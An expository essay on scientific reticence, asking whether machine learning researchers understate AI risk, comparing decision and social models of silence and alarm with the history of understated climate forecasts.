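# Scientific Reticence and the Understatement of Risk in Machine Learning Research

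## What counts as understating a risk, and how it could be detected

Scientific reticence is scientists' reluctance to state a danger publicly as strongly as their evidence or beliefs would support. The phrase comes from a climate paper, Hansen's *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007). In machine learning, the suspicion is that researchers understate dangers their own work might create. Some observers think that career, funding and reputational pressures push these researchers towards silence, while others think the same pressures encourage alarm.

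The typical case is a researcher who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe in an anonymous survey and never mentions the possibility in a paper. There are probably many such people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, put at least a 10% chance on AI causing human extinction or something about as bad. Because the survey was anonymous, nobody can look up what those respondents went on to publish. Even if their names were known, silence in their papers would not show that they had held back, because a paper on faster training of image classifiers, for example, has no natural place for its author's views on extinction.

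Researchers can also have mundane reasons for not mentioning a risk. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Andrew Critch and David Krueger knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects) at length. They attributed this partly to the fact that most work relevant to existential safety also helps with smaller problems, and researchers explain the work in terms of those problems because they are more concrete.

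### The terms

Underclaiming is stating less than the evidence supports, either about what a system can do or about the harm it could cause. Overclaiming is stating more. Reticence is a disposition, while underclaiming occurs in a particular statement. People can underclaim without a motive, simply by citing carelessly. Strategic underclaiming is done on purpose, to protect a career, an employer, credibility or influence.

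Self-censorship means withholding a view or finding, without being ordered to, because of the consequences one expects. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* (Clark, Jussim and colleagues, 2023) treats it as one form of scientific censorship, defined as obstructing ideas for reasons other than low scientific quality. Preference falsification goes beyond withholding, since the person responds to social pressure by publicly expressing a view they don't hold.

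A statement about risk can match the researcher's beliefs but not the evidence, or the reverse. A researcher who has read little about AI risk, thinks it negligible and says so is sincere, but may still be underclaiming. Another may privately fear far more than the evidence supports and publish only what it does support, which makes that researcher reticent but is not underclaiming.

Understating capability also differs from understating danger. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) uses "underclaiming" for scholarly claims which imply that the best systems can do much less than they can. Such claims can mislead even when every sentence is true. For example, a paper could accurately report that BERT, a language model from 2018, scored slightly below chance on one test of commonsense reasoning. A reader who took this to be true of language models in general would be badly wrong, because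 the newer DeBERTa scored 96% on the same test.

Someone can understate a system's capability to emphasize its harms. For example, a critic of biased hiring software may insist that the software understands nothing, hoping to discourage its use. Bowman calls this strategic underclaiming and expects it to backfire, because a company that can see the software working will distrust the critic even about harms, where the critic may be right. A firm does the reverse when it advertises what its model can do and keeps quiet about misuse. Understating capability also understates harm only when the hazard grows with capability. People who believe that models cannot do chemistry, for instance, will not prepare for one that can help to design a weapon.

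### Five explanations of a mild statement

Suppose a researcher tells a journalist that catastrophic risk from AI "deserves some attention". A remark this mild has at least five possible explanations.

The researcher may simply think the risk is small. In the 2023 survey, about 55% of those asked attributed other people's concerns about future AI risk largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. That could mean knowing less about AI safety makes people less concerned, or that people who see no danger don't bother to read about it.

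A researcher may also understate a risk because they are following a norm of caution. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, in *Climate change prediction* (2013), proposed that scientists tend to prefer the less alarming of the estimates their evidence allows, a habit they named "erring on the side of least drama". They argued that scientists demand stronger evidence for dramatic conclusions than for undramatic ones, and that they do so because of ordinary scientific values such as restraint and dispassion. Someone who has absorbed this norm may not realize they are holding anything back. In machine learning, caution can also take the form of a narrow view of what the researcher's job includes. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) lists two familiar claims of this sort: that long-term impacts are too difficult to predict, and that social impacts lie outside machine learning researchers' expertise.

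A researcher may also understate a risk for fear of losing a grant or no longer being taken seriously by colleagues. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) describes an argument, labelled "Keep it Quiet", that raising concerns about AI risk could jeopardise research funding and bring on government regulation. Those consequences would affect the whole field, so a researcher might keep quiet out of loyalty as much as self-interest. Clark and colleagues similarly argue that scientists in general suppress ideas partly to protect themselves and partly to protect colleagues or the public.

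A contractual promise not to criticise the company, or the company's review of papers before publication, can limit what researchers say regardless of how they feel. This is not strictly self-censorship, because someone else has imposed the restriction. The two are hard to separate in practice, because an employee who guesses what the reviewers would strike out and omits it beforehand is self-censoring.

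Finally, a researcher may use mild language because they think it persuades better. An official who has heard many predictions of doom may listen longer to someone who talks about testing standards. A researcher who chooses mild words for this reason might do so even with nothing to fear from speaking more strongly.

The remark is identical in all five cases, so an observer can't tell them apart by reading it closely. The other evidence an observer should expect to find depends on which explanation is correct.

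| Explanation | Private belief, compared with the public remark | What should change the remark |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks the risk is small | The same | New evidence or arguments |
| Follows a norm of caution | Often stronger, if someone asks for a best guess | Firmer evidence, or a setting that invites guesses |
| Fears a cost | Stronger | Anonymity, or a change in what colleagues and funders reward |
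| Contract or employer | Stronger, if the restriction matters | Release from the restriction |
| Thinks mildness persuades | Stronger | A different audience |

Four of the five explanations suggest that researchers hold stronger views in private than they express in public. Finding such a gap is therefore evidence against the fifth, sincere unconcern, but does little to distinguish among the other four. Several explanations are also likely to apply at once. Brysse and colleagues argue that outside attacks on climate scientists push in the same direction as the scientists' own instincts, which makes the two influences hard to separate.

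Asking people for their reasons is of limited help. Clark and colleagues note that reviewers are often unaware that moral or political concerns have affected their judgement of a paper, and that nearly every paper has flaws they can cite. They describe an experiment by Stephen Ceci and others that avoided this problem by sending ethics boards research proposals that were identical except for the group whose treatment the study would examine. The boards were more likely to reject proposals to test for discrimination against white men than proposals about women or minorities. They justified the rejections with respectable objections, such as small samples, and only comparing the decisions showed that they applied these objections inconsistently.

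### Three yardsticks

One way to judge whether a warning understated a risk is to compare it with what happened later. Brysse and colleagues cite a 2001 report by the UN's climate panel that projected sea level rise of less than 2 mm a year, while the measured rate from 1993 to 2006 was 3.3 mm. People can dispute such comparisons even when the measurements are good. In Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*, the researcher Alexis Berg objected that climate scientists had made broadly consistent projections since at least the 1980s. A forecast can also turn out too low without having understated the risk, if it was the best reading of the evidence at the time.

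Claims about AI capability can soon be tested by running newer models. Nobody would be left to check a prediction of extinction that came true, and survival would be only weak evidence about which estimate of the risk was better. If one researcher puts the chance of catastrophe this century at 10% and another puts it at 1%, a century without catastrophe has a probability of 0.90 on the first estimate and 0.99 on the second, so it would favour the second by a factor of only 1.1.

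Researchers' public statements can also be compared with their private beliefs, which outsiders learn about through surveys, interviews or leaks. The most useful studies measure both what people believe and how reluctant they are to say it. In *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues (2024) anonymously surveyed 470 professors about ten taboo conclusions in social science. The professors rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that each conclusion was true or false, and how reluctant they would be to share their beliefs about it in a professional setting. Those more confident that the conclusions were true reported more self-censorship. If they behave as they reported, anyone who judges the field by its public statements will underestimate support for those conclusions. The same two questions would work well for AI risk, though fear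 may be a bigger factor in the psychology survey because its topics, which include race and sex differences, are politically charged.

One weakness of surveys is participation bias, which arises when people who respond differ from those who do not. In the psychology study, 470 of 4,603 invited professors took part. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) had a response rate of 7.6%. The bias could run in either direction. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that he had declined to take the 2023 survey because many questions assumed an "AI-doomer" perspective. Refusals like his would leave worried researchers overrepresented, but people anxious to hide their fears may also stay away, which would have the opposite effect.

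Surveys also differ in what they count as a catastrophe, so a 10% answer means something different in each. The 2023 survey asked about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP, the branch of AI concerned with text and speech) about a disaster at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Some respondents objected that they would have agreed with a milder version. A newer study, described in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), set the threshold at more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage.

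A contributor to *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most machine learning researchers have no state of mind that a probability of AI catastrophe would represent well, though they will give a figure if asked in a survey. If so, the researcher with the 10% estimate may have had no settled belief to conceal.

Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to guess how many of their peers would agree with each statement, which partly avoids this problem. The guesses can reveal pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately share a view but each thinks few others do. 67% of respondents agreed that most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value, 19 points more than they had predicted on average. The critics may keep quiet in public, or, as the researchers also suggest, everyone may hear them but assume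 they are a small minority.

The remaining method is to compare what the same person says under different incentives, such as on and off the record, or before and after leaving a company. This removes differences in temperament and training. Axios reported that almost every AI leader its journalists questioned in private named a killer pathogen as their greatest worry, and that these people say so publicly "in more careful ways". But the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, had signed an open letter about AI-derived bioweapons the month before. The worry was therefore already public in substance, and the evidence that these leaders express it more strongly in private is the reporters' impression.

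People also change their minds. Someone who leaves a company in 2024 and warns of risks in 2026 has seen two more years of models, so the best comparisons ask the same person the same question within a short time. A former employee may also have new incentives that bias what they say, such as a book to sell or an organisation to fund. And a change that should make people freer to speak may not have that effect. In the psychology survey, tenured professors reported as much self-censorship and fear of being fired as untenured ones.

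Each body of evidence relies on some of these yardsticks more than others. Later outcomes matter most for the climate record and for capability claims in machine learning papers. Surveys of AI researchers and evidence of self-censorship in biosafety depend on private belief, because a withheld view becomes known only when somebody admits to it or leaks it. Accounts from inside AI companies combine private belief with comparisons of what people say before and after changing jobs. Comparing what people tell different audiences is the best way to spot tactical mildness. All three yardsticks can also reveal exaggeration, when the public statement turns out to be the stronger one.

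### Which danger?

A comparison also has to be about the same hazard, because researchers worry about many different ones. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers what one thing worried them most, the answers included malicious use, misinformation, lost jobs, bias, and the difficulty of keeping AI systems aligned with human values and under human control. Only 3% named existential risk. This does not contradict the 2023 survey, because a person can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about something more likely or more immediate.

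A researcher may be frank about one kind of risk and silent about another. Bowman discussed racial and gender bias in language systems as a well-documented problem, but in the same paper had to explain catastrophic risk from scratch because the NLP literature rarely mentioned it. Critch and Krueger had the opposite emphasis, and acknowledged that their focus on existential safety led them to neglect many other safety and social issues. Specialisation could explain either emphasis. A chief executive who signs a letter about AI-derived bioweapons has been open about misuse, but the signature doesn't show what they would say in private about losing control of a model.

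## Why incentives could produce silence or alarm: the theoretical models

Anyone deciding whether to warn the public about a possible danger can err by raising the alarm over something harmless or by keeping quiet about something real. These mistakes usually differ in how much harm they do and whom they harm. Philosophers, economists and sociologists have developed several theories about the consequences. They wrote about drug testing, riots, revolutions and investment, but much of their reasoning also applies to a researcher deciding whether to speak about AI risk.

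### Inductive risk

Inductive risk is the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this risk forces scientists to make ethical choices. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want far more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required before accepting that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously considered the problem in that form.

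One objection is that scientists could report the probability and let others decide what to do about it. Rudner replied that reporting a probability of 10% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 10%, which again requires a judgement that the evidence is good enough. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics who faulted Rudner's argument but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. For example, an adviser whose honest view is "somewhere between 1% and 20%" still has to decide which part of that range goes in the summary.

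Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, showed that such choices also arise well before anyone writes a summary. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats dosed for two years with dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Pathologists evaluated the same slides of rat liver three times between 1978 and 1990 and counted a different number of tumours each time. The paper industry requested the last count, in which seven pathologists disagreed and decided by majority vote. Their count led Maine to relax its regulation. Dioxin will look safer than it is if a pathologist calls every borderline growth harmless, and more dangerous if the pathologist calls them all cancerous. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would not have solved this, because the livers of the heavily dosed rats showed other signs of poisoning.

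Some philosophers think scientists should let the people who use their results weigh the consequences of error. Douglas answers that those people never see judgements like the ones the pathologists made about borderline slides, since a regulator sees only the tumour count. Machine learning researchers make similar judgements. A researcher testing a language model has to decide whether a false answer counts as deception or as an ordinary mistake, and readers of the paper may see only the resulting percentage.

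Better experiments can reduce both false alarms and missed dangers, but they are expensive (Douglas gives about $3 million for a two-year cancer study of 200 rats). With a given experiment, reducing one kind of error increases the other. Institutions settle this trade-off differently. *Gatekeeping* (2026) quotes Douglas's observation that emergency rooms accept a great many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

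### A threshold for warning

Rudner and Douglas were concerned with costs to patients, the public and industry. Researchers also face costs of their own, and a small decision model shows how much these can matter. Suppose a researcher believes that a danger is real with probability p. Warning brings credit worth B if the danger turns out to be real, and a loss of C, in reputation for instance, if it does not. Speaking also has an immediate cost S either way, such as an awkward conversation with an employer. Silence brings nothing. The researcher gains by warning if

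pB > (1 − p)C + S,

which is the same as

p > (C + S)/(B + C).

If a false alarm hurts the researcher four times as much as a correct warning helps (B = 1, C = 4) and speaking carries no immediate penalty (S = 0), the researcher should warn only when p is above 80%. Raising S to 0.5 raises the threshold to 90%. Once S is as large as B, the researcher never gains by warning, however certain the danger.

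Now suppose that a missed warning does society 100 times as much harm as a false alarm. Society would benefit from a warning about any danger with a probability above 1/101, or about 1%. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% is far above society's threshold but far below their own. They can stay silent without being dishonest or unusually timid, because the penalties they face differ from everybody else's.

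The same model also produces too many warnings. If a false alarm carries almost no penalty for the speaker (C = 0.005, with B = 1 and S = 0), the speaker's threshold falls to about 0.5%, half of society's threshold. S can also be negative, since some audiences reward people for sounding the alarm whether or not they prove right. A reward of 0.005 for speaking (S = −0.005) would lower this speaker's threshold to zero.

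These numbers are illustrative, but the model's implication for extinction does not depend on them. Nobody would be around to give credit for a correct warning of extinction, so B is close to zero. C may also be small, because a warning without a deadline is hard to prove wrong. If so, the decision to speak depends mainly on S. At almost any level of belief in the risk, a self-interested researcher stays silent if colleagues disapprove of such talk and speaks if the audience applauds it. Under the model, one community could therefore stay silent while another raises the alarm, even if both hold identical views about the risk.

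Society's 1% threshold may be too low because it leaves out the trust lost through false alarms. Of the warnings issued at exactly 1% confidence, 99 in 100 would be false, and people would soon stop listening. Counting that harm raises the threshold. If a missed warning is only 10 times as bad as a false one, the threshold is about 9%. The model also treats warning as a yes-or-no choice, when a researcher could say "I think it's about 10%". That option should narrow the gap, unless journalists and colleagues hear any such number as a prediction of disaster.

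### Hidden views and misread colleagues

In the threshold model, the researcher's payoff does not include preventing the catastrophe. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) makes a similar assumption about citizens living under a government they dislike. Kuran's citizens ignore the effect of their own public stance on who rules because it is so small. They consider only the rewards and punishments for what they say and the discomfort of saying something they don't believe. In Kuran's account of preference falsification, a person's private view is the one they would express in a secret ballot.

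The rewards for siding with the opposition grow as more people join it. A regime that most people hate can therefore look secure for years and then lose its support within weeks. Kuran's main example is Iran, where a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure 16 months before he fell. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately doubted that it would succeed. Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) later applied the idea to Eastern Europe, arguing that people who hid their dislike of communist rule misled even themselves about the chances of an uprising.

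AI researchers who speak out do not face a secret police. Mild penalties should silence only people who are mildly uncomfortable keeping quiet, so preference falsification should be weaker among AI researchers than it was in Iran. The theory also risks explaining too much, because someone can easily infer hidden dissent after a revolution or claim it exists where no revolution ever comes. Testing the theory requires measuring private opinion while people are still keeping quiet.

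Pluralistic ignorance occurs when people misjudge what others in their group think. In the classic study (Prentice and Miller, 1993), Princeton undergraduates typically rated themselves as less comfortable with drinking on campus than the average student. According to *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which reconstructed three of the surveys with 468 students in total, those who misjudged the norm in this way were also less likely to act on their views and felt more alienated. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) summarises a study in Saudi Arabia in which most young married men privately supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. Only about 4% of their wives worked outside the home.

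Silence caused by pluralistic ignorance should be easy to break. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) reviews research in which people quickly changed their behaviour once they learned what others really thought. A researcher who wrongly expects ridicule is overestimating S, and a published survey could correct the mistake. The 2023 survey of AI researchers offered such a correction by showing that many of them took extinction seriously. If pluralistic ignorance had been the main reason researchers kept quiet, those who read the results should have become more willing to talk. If they stayed just as quiet, they were probably afraid of something other than their colleagues' opinions, or had little they wanted to say.

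### Cascades

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter 1978) had already described a process like Kuran's sudden revolutions, in riots, strikes and people waiting to leave a boring lecture. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before they will. In the paper's example, applied here to warnings, one of 100 researchers will speak even if nobody else does, a second will speak once one person has, a third once two have, and so on up to a threshold of 99. The first speaks, which brings in the second, and eventually all 100 have spoken. If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the first researcher still speaks, but nobody is willing to be second and the other 99 stay silent.

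An outsider would probably describe the first group as alarmed and the second as calm apart from one eccentric, although 99 of the 100 people are the same. Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer what individuals think from what a group does. This applies both to silence and to bursts of speech, such as the statements by AI company insiders in September 2026. Many people can start talking within a few weeks because a few others did, even if hardly anyone has changed their mind about the risk.

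The one-person difference matters less in a more realistic version of the model. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) adds chance to people's decisions, so someone might speak slightly before or after their threshold is reached. Under one setting, a person with a threshold of 2 who sees one speaker has a 45% chance of joining in, so the gap that stopped Granovetter's cascade is not much of an obstacle. In the simulations, a little randomness made outcomes more predictable and could start a cascade even in a group with nobody willing to go first. If this is right, a long silence in a large field is somewhat better evidence of low concern than Granovetter's example suggests, though people with very high thresholds would still keep quiet.

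### Reputational herding

Researchers also look to each other for clues about the truth, and want to be seen as good judges of it. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, modelled managers in this position and found that they can rationally copy earlier decisions and ignore their own information. Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *Reputational Herding*, summarises their reasoning as "share the blame", because a manager looks less foolish when others make the same mistake. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, showed that herding generally arises even without the condition Scharfstein and Stein thought necessary, that able managers make similar errors.

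Invented numbers can illustrate one of the cases Ottaviani and Sørensen analyse. Two researchers test, one after the other, whether a new AI system is dangerous. Everyone starts out 60% confident that it is harmless, and each test gives the right answer 70% of the time. Some researchers run better tests than others, but nobody knows who they are, so people will judge researchers by whether they turn out to be right.

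The first test indicates that the system is harmless. The first researcher reports this, and confidence that the system is harmless rises to 78%. The second test indicates danger, which lowers the second researcher's confidence back to 60%. "Harmless" is still the more likely answer, so a researcher who wants to be proved right reports it, and nobody else learns about the worrying result. A third researcher can see that the second would have reported "harmless" whatever the test showed, and so learns nothing from that report. If the third test also indicates danger, the third researcher will reason the same way and keep quiet about the result too.

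The second researcher thinks there is a 40% chance that the system is dangerous, far above the 1% at which society would want a warning. Rewarding people for being right encourages them to report the most likely outcome, which is usually not a catastrophe. Herding can also spread alarm. If everyone had started out 60% confident that the system was dangerous, and the first test had also indicated danger, later researchers would have suppressed their reassuring results.

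### Unequal scrutiny

In the models described so far, someone knows more than they say. *Global warming estimates, media expectations, and the asymmetry of scientific challenge* (Freudenburg and Muselli, 2010) describes how a field can understate a danger even when every scientist in it speaks freely. The idea came from Paul Hirt's history of logging on American public land. The timber industry, often allied with the US Forest Service, supported research suggesting that forests could sustain heavy logging, and hired skilled experts to attack research that suggested otherwise. Optimistic estimates faced no comparable attack. The accepted figure for sustainable logging ended up more than twice as high as later work supported, though the scientists involved may have believed all along that they were giving their best estimates.

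Suppose researchers publish 20 mistaken studies that exaggerate a danger and 20 that understate it. Motivated critics expose 16 of the first group, while ordinary peer review catches 4 of the second. That leaves 4 uncorrected studies that exaggerate the danger and 16 that understate it. Norms of fairness can add to the problem, because scientists who try to hear both sides may too readily accept claims that nobody has examined closely.

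Freudenburg and Muselli tested the idea on climate science by collecting 137 reports of new findings in four American newspapers. Of these, 117 reported that climate change or its effects were worse than scientists had thought, 15 that they were about as expected, and 5 that they were milder. To make the test harder to pass, they chose newspapers that earlier research had found to exaggerate doubts about climate science. That choice does not remove journalists' preference for bad news, which would also produce a lopsided count. Even if the earlier estimates were too low, the count does not show that unequal scrutiny was the cause, because a general reluctance among scientists to sound dramatic would produce the same pattern.

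In machine learning the pressure could come from either side. Companies have the money and staff to contest alarming findings about their products. A community organised around AI risk might criticise reassuring papers closely and accept frightening ones with little scrutiny. Freudenburg and Muselli draw on Brian Martin's finding that dissent is most likely to be suppressed where nearly all the research money comes from organisations that want a technology to expand. The source of funding is therefore one of the first things to check.

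### What to look for

The models make different predictions, although some overlap. The table lists the predictions for the case in which researchers understate danger. Their direction reverses if researchers exaggerate danger.

| Model | What observers should find if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning threshold | People speak more once a false alarm costs them less, for example after tenure or a move to a more tolerant employer | No change in what people say when the penalties change |
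| Preference falsification | The same people express more worry anonymously than under their own names | Matching answers in both settings |
| Pluralistic ignorance | Researchers underestimate how worried their colleagues are, and say more once they learn the truth | Accurate guesses, or no effect from correcting them |
| Threshold cascade | A sudden rush of public statements while anonymous surveys barely move | Private worry rising just before the rush, and by as much |
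| Reputational herding | Estimates cluster around early, prominent ones, especially among people still making their names | Equally varied estimates from people who have and have not seen others' answers |
| Unequal scrutiny | Reviewers demand more of alarming papers, and later evidence mostly shows the danger to be worse | Later corrections in both directions equally often |

Asking researchers anonymously is the most useful of these tests, but it cannot detect unequal scrutiny. Researchers form their private beliefs by reading the literature, so if the literature is too reassuring, their anonymous answers will be too. Only later evidence, or a direct comparison of how reviewers treat reassuring and alarming papers, would reveal the bias.

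Tenure is a weak test of the threshold model. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to wait for more colleagues to join a strike before joining themselves, and a researcher with an established reputation similarly has less to lose from being wrong once. But tenured psychologists reported as much self-censorship as untenured ones, perhaps because senior people have other things at stake, such as students who need jobs or a laboratory to fund. Without a separate measure of those stakes, the model could fit almost any result about tenure.

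### What the models leave out

All these models explain what people say given what they believe, and most treat the belief as fixed. Granovetter states that his models do not consider where preferences come from. But incentives may also change beliefs. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, found six speakers who said that researchers and institutions engage in motivated thinking, self-censorship or denial because the risks are unsettling. An anonymous survey would reveal self-censorship but not successful denial, since people who have talked themselves out of a worry no longer have it to report. Another speaker in the same study attributed talk of existential risk to men's anxiety about their status, but neither accusation is evidence about whether the risk is real.

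Researchers can also simply disagree about the risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they clustered around two views of AI, as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent. Someone who holds the first view will sound mild under any incentives. People who hold the second view may see this mildness as cowardice, and people who hold the first may see the other group's warnings as a bid for attention. Yet 78% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so the two groups have more in common than these impressions suggest.

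Researchers' stated views can differ between employers because of who chooses to work where, even if no one is holding back. Suppose half of 1,000 researchers are worried about catastrophe, and 20% of the worried and 60% of the rest go to work for AI companies. A quarter of the companies' researchers will then be worried, compared with two thirds of those elsewhere. A survey would show a large gap between industry and everyone else, even if every answer was frank. The same applies to organisations that fund work on AI risk, which attract people who were already alarmed. Following individuals as they change jobs only partly solves the problem, since some of them move because their views have changed.

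## Climate science: were the warnings too mild?

Climate scientists have published numerical forecasts since the early 1970s, and enough time has passed to compare many of them with what happened. Nobody can do this for predictions of an AI catastrophe, so climate is the best available test of whether a field under pressure understates a danger. The main critics who accuse climate scientists of understatement are James Hansen, who directed NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, and a group of researchers that includes the historian Naomi Oreskes, but many climate scientists reject the accusation.

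### Hansen's argument

During a lawsuit that car manufacturers brought against California's air regulator, a lawyer asked Hansen to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed that sea level would probably rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. Hansen couldn't think of one on the spot, though he had sensed deep concern about the ice sheets in conversations and emails with the scientists who studied them. In his 2007 paper, he tried to explain why they did not express that concern in public.

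The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, had just projected that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 cm this century. Its figures covered the expansion of warming seawater, melting mountain glaciers and melting on the surface of the ice sheets. The IPCC openly left out any acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica into the sea, because it thought nobody understood this well enough to predict. Hansen objected that the public would read precise numbers covering part of the problem as a forecast of the whole, and noted that journalists were already reporting "reduced" projections.

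Hansen expected the missing part to dominate. Melting snow exposes darker, wetter ice that absorbs more sunlight. The meltwater drains to the base of the ice sheet and helps it slide, while warmer seawater thins the floating shelves that hold the glaciers back. Because these processes reinforce one another, he thought the loss of ice could grow exponentially. As an example, he supposed that the ice sheets would add 1 cm to sea level between 2005 and 2015, and that the amount added would double each decade. The table compares this with a steady rise of 1 cm a decade.

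| Year | Total rise from ice sheets since 2005, steady loss | Total rise, loss doubling every decade |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1 cm | 1 cm |
| 2025 | 2 cm | 3 cm |
| 2035 | 3 cm | 7 cm |
| 2055 | 5 cm | 31 cm |
| 2095 | 9 cm | 511 cm |

Hansen admitted that he could not prove the ten-year doubling time. By 2025 the two assumptions differ by only a centimetre, so nearly two decades of measurements since the paper have done little to show whether he was right about the end of the century. The next decade should be more informative, because if the doubling continues, the ice sheets alone will add 4 mm a year between 2025 and 2035, slightly more than the average rise of about 3.8 mm a year from all causes since 2018.

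Hansen explained his colleagues' silence by pointing to John Mercer, a glaciologist who warned in 1978 that global warming could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet and raise sea level by several metres. Hansen noticed that people treated the scientists who called Mercer alarmist as more authoritative, and he believed that those who preached caution were more successful at getting research funding. He also thought scientists worried more about crying wolf, which could embarrass them soon, than about a disaster decades away.

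Hansen said he lost funding over a paper he and his colleagues published in 1981. It predicted that the 1980s would probably be the warmest decade on record and that warming would stand out from natural variation in the 1990s. Both predictions came true. Hansen (2017), in *Scientific Reticence*, recalls that NASA had supported the work with $230,000 a year and that the Department of Energy had promised to continue the funding. The department then withdrew its promise, and its managers cited published criticisms of the paper. This is Hansen's own account, and the managers may simply have found the criticisms convincing. One critic, S. I. Rasool, made the opposite accusation, that some researchers felt compelled to emphasise the worst case to get the attention of those who controlled the funding.

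The 2007 paper's best evidence for a gap between scientists' private and public views is a report in *Science* on a 1989 conference. Hansen had recently told Congress that human activity was already warming the planet. One participant guessed that most of those present would say in a secret ballot that the greenhouse warming was "probably there", but no ballot was held. Another was bothered that a scientist was telling Congress "things that we are reluctant to say ourselves".

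Hansen thought the IPCC's caution gave it authority, so he did not want it to become bolder. Instead, he proposed that the US National Academy of Sciences assemble leading scientists to hear the evidence on ice sheets and promptly publish a report in plain language, with appropriate caveats.

### Forecasts that fell short

To test the charge that climate scientists were alarmist, Brysse and colleagues drew on several earlier reviews that compared IPCC projections with measurements. Besides the shortfall in the sea level projections, the reviews found that Arctic summer sea ice had shrunk much faster than in any model in the IPCC's 2007 report. Temperature had risen by 0.33°C in the 16 years after 1990, towards the top of the range the IPCC gave in 2001. The IPCC's projections also left out the carbon that thawing permafrost could release, although permafrost holds more than twice as much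 carbon as the atmosphere.

Some forecasts overestimated the change. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, projected more warming than occurred, and its central estimate of sea level rise was too high. The IPCC also made somewhat stronger claims about hurricanes than a later group of ten specialists did. The reviews used overlapping data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, and many of the comparisons covered less than two decades. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that forecasts may also fall short because they lag behind a system that responds nonlinearly, whatever the forecasters' temperament.

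They also interviewed scientists about two cases. In January 1992 NASA researchers found high levels of an ozone-destroying chemical over the Arctic, and in February they warned that a major ozone hole could open there that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused NASA of crying wolf for ideological reasons, and a government scientist at another agency compared the affair to "Chicken Little research". NASA had warned only that a hole *could* develop, but its critics treated the warning as a failed prediction, so hedging gave the agency little protection. A NASA spokesman said the agency would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". An Arctic hole comparable to some Antarctic ones did form in 2011.

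Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told the interviewers that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios were worse than the ones the IPCC published. Neil Harris, who had contributed to two IPCC reports, thought each had underemphasised the more extreme possibilities. He partly blamed the fossil fuel industry's vilification of Ben Santer, lead author of a 1995 chapter attributing warming to human activity. These insider statements are useful, but they describe what other scientists believed and give no numbers that anyone could check.

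The other case was the sea-level projection that had troubled Hansen. The IPCC's authors left possible rapid changes in ice flow out of their numbers. They could instead have used the existing ice-sheet models with warnings about their faults, presented several rough estimates side by side, or described their figures as a probable minimum. Several of them said in interviews that the omission was the best judgement possible at the time. Brysse and colleagues accept that this may be true, but point out that it was also the least alarming option. Soon afterwards individual scientists published estimates as high as two metres.

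Political attacks could explain some of this caution, but Brysse and colleagues doubt they explain all of it, because the IPCC recruits scientists from around the world and the attacks were worst in the United States. They put more weight on scientists' own norm of restraint. Scientists learn to distrust emotion, so they resist dramatic results that provoke it. The researchers found similar resistance in the debate over whether a meteorite killed the dinosaurs, in which no industry had a stake. One palaeontologist wrote that colleagues preferred explanations satisfying a "principle of minimum astonishment". But geologists had a particular history of rejecting catastrophes, which they associated with religious accounts of the Earth. Physicists, chemists and machine learning researchers don't share that history.

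### Speaking with one voice

A panel's report can be milder than its members' views even if none of them is timid. In *Discerning Experts* (2019), Oppenheimer, Oreskes and colleagues studied how scientists reach judgements when they assess research for governments. They summarised their findings in *Scientists Have Been Underestimating the Pace of Climate Change*, published in Scientific American. Many scientists feared that officials would mistake open disagreement for ignorance and use it as an excuse to do nothing, so they looked for statements that everyone could accept.

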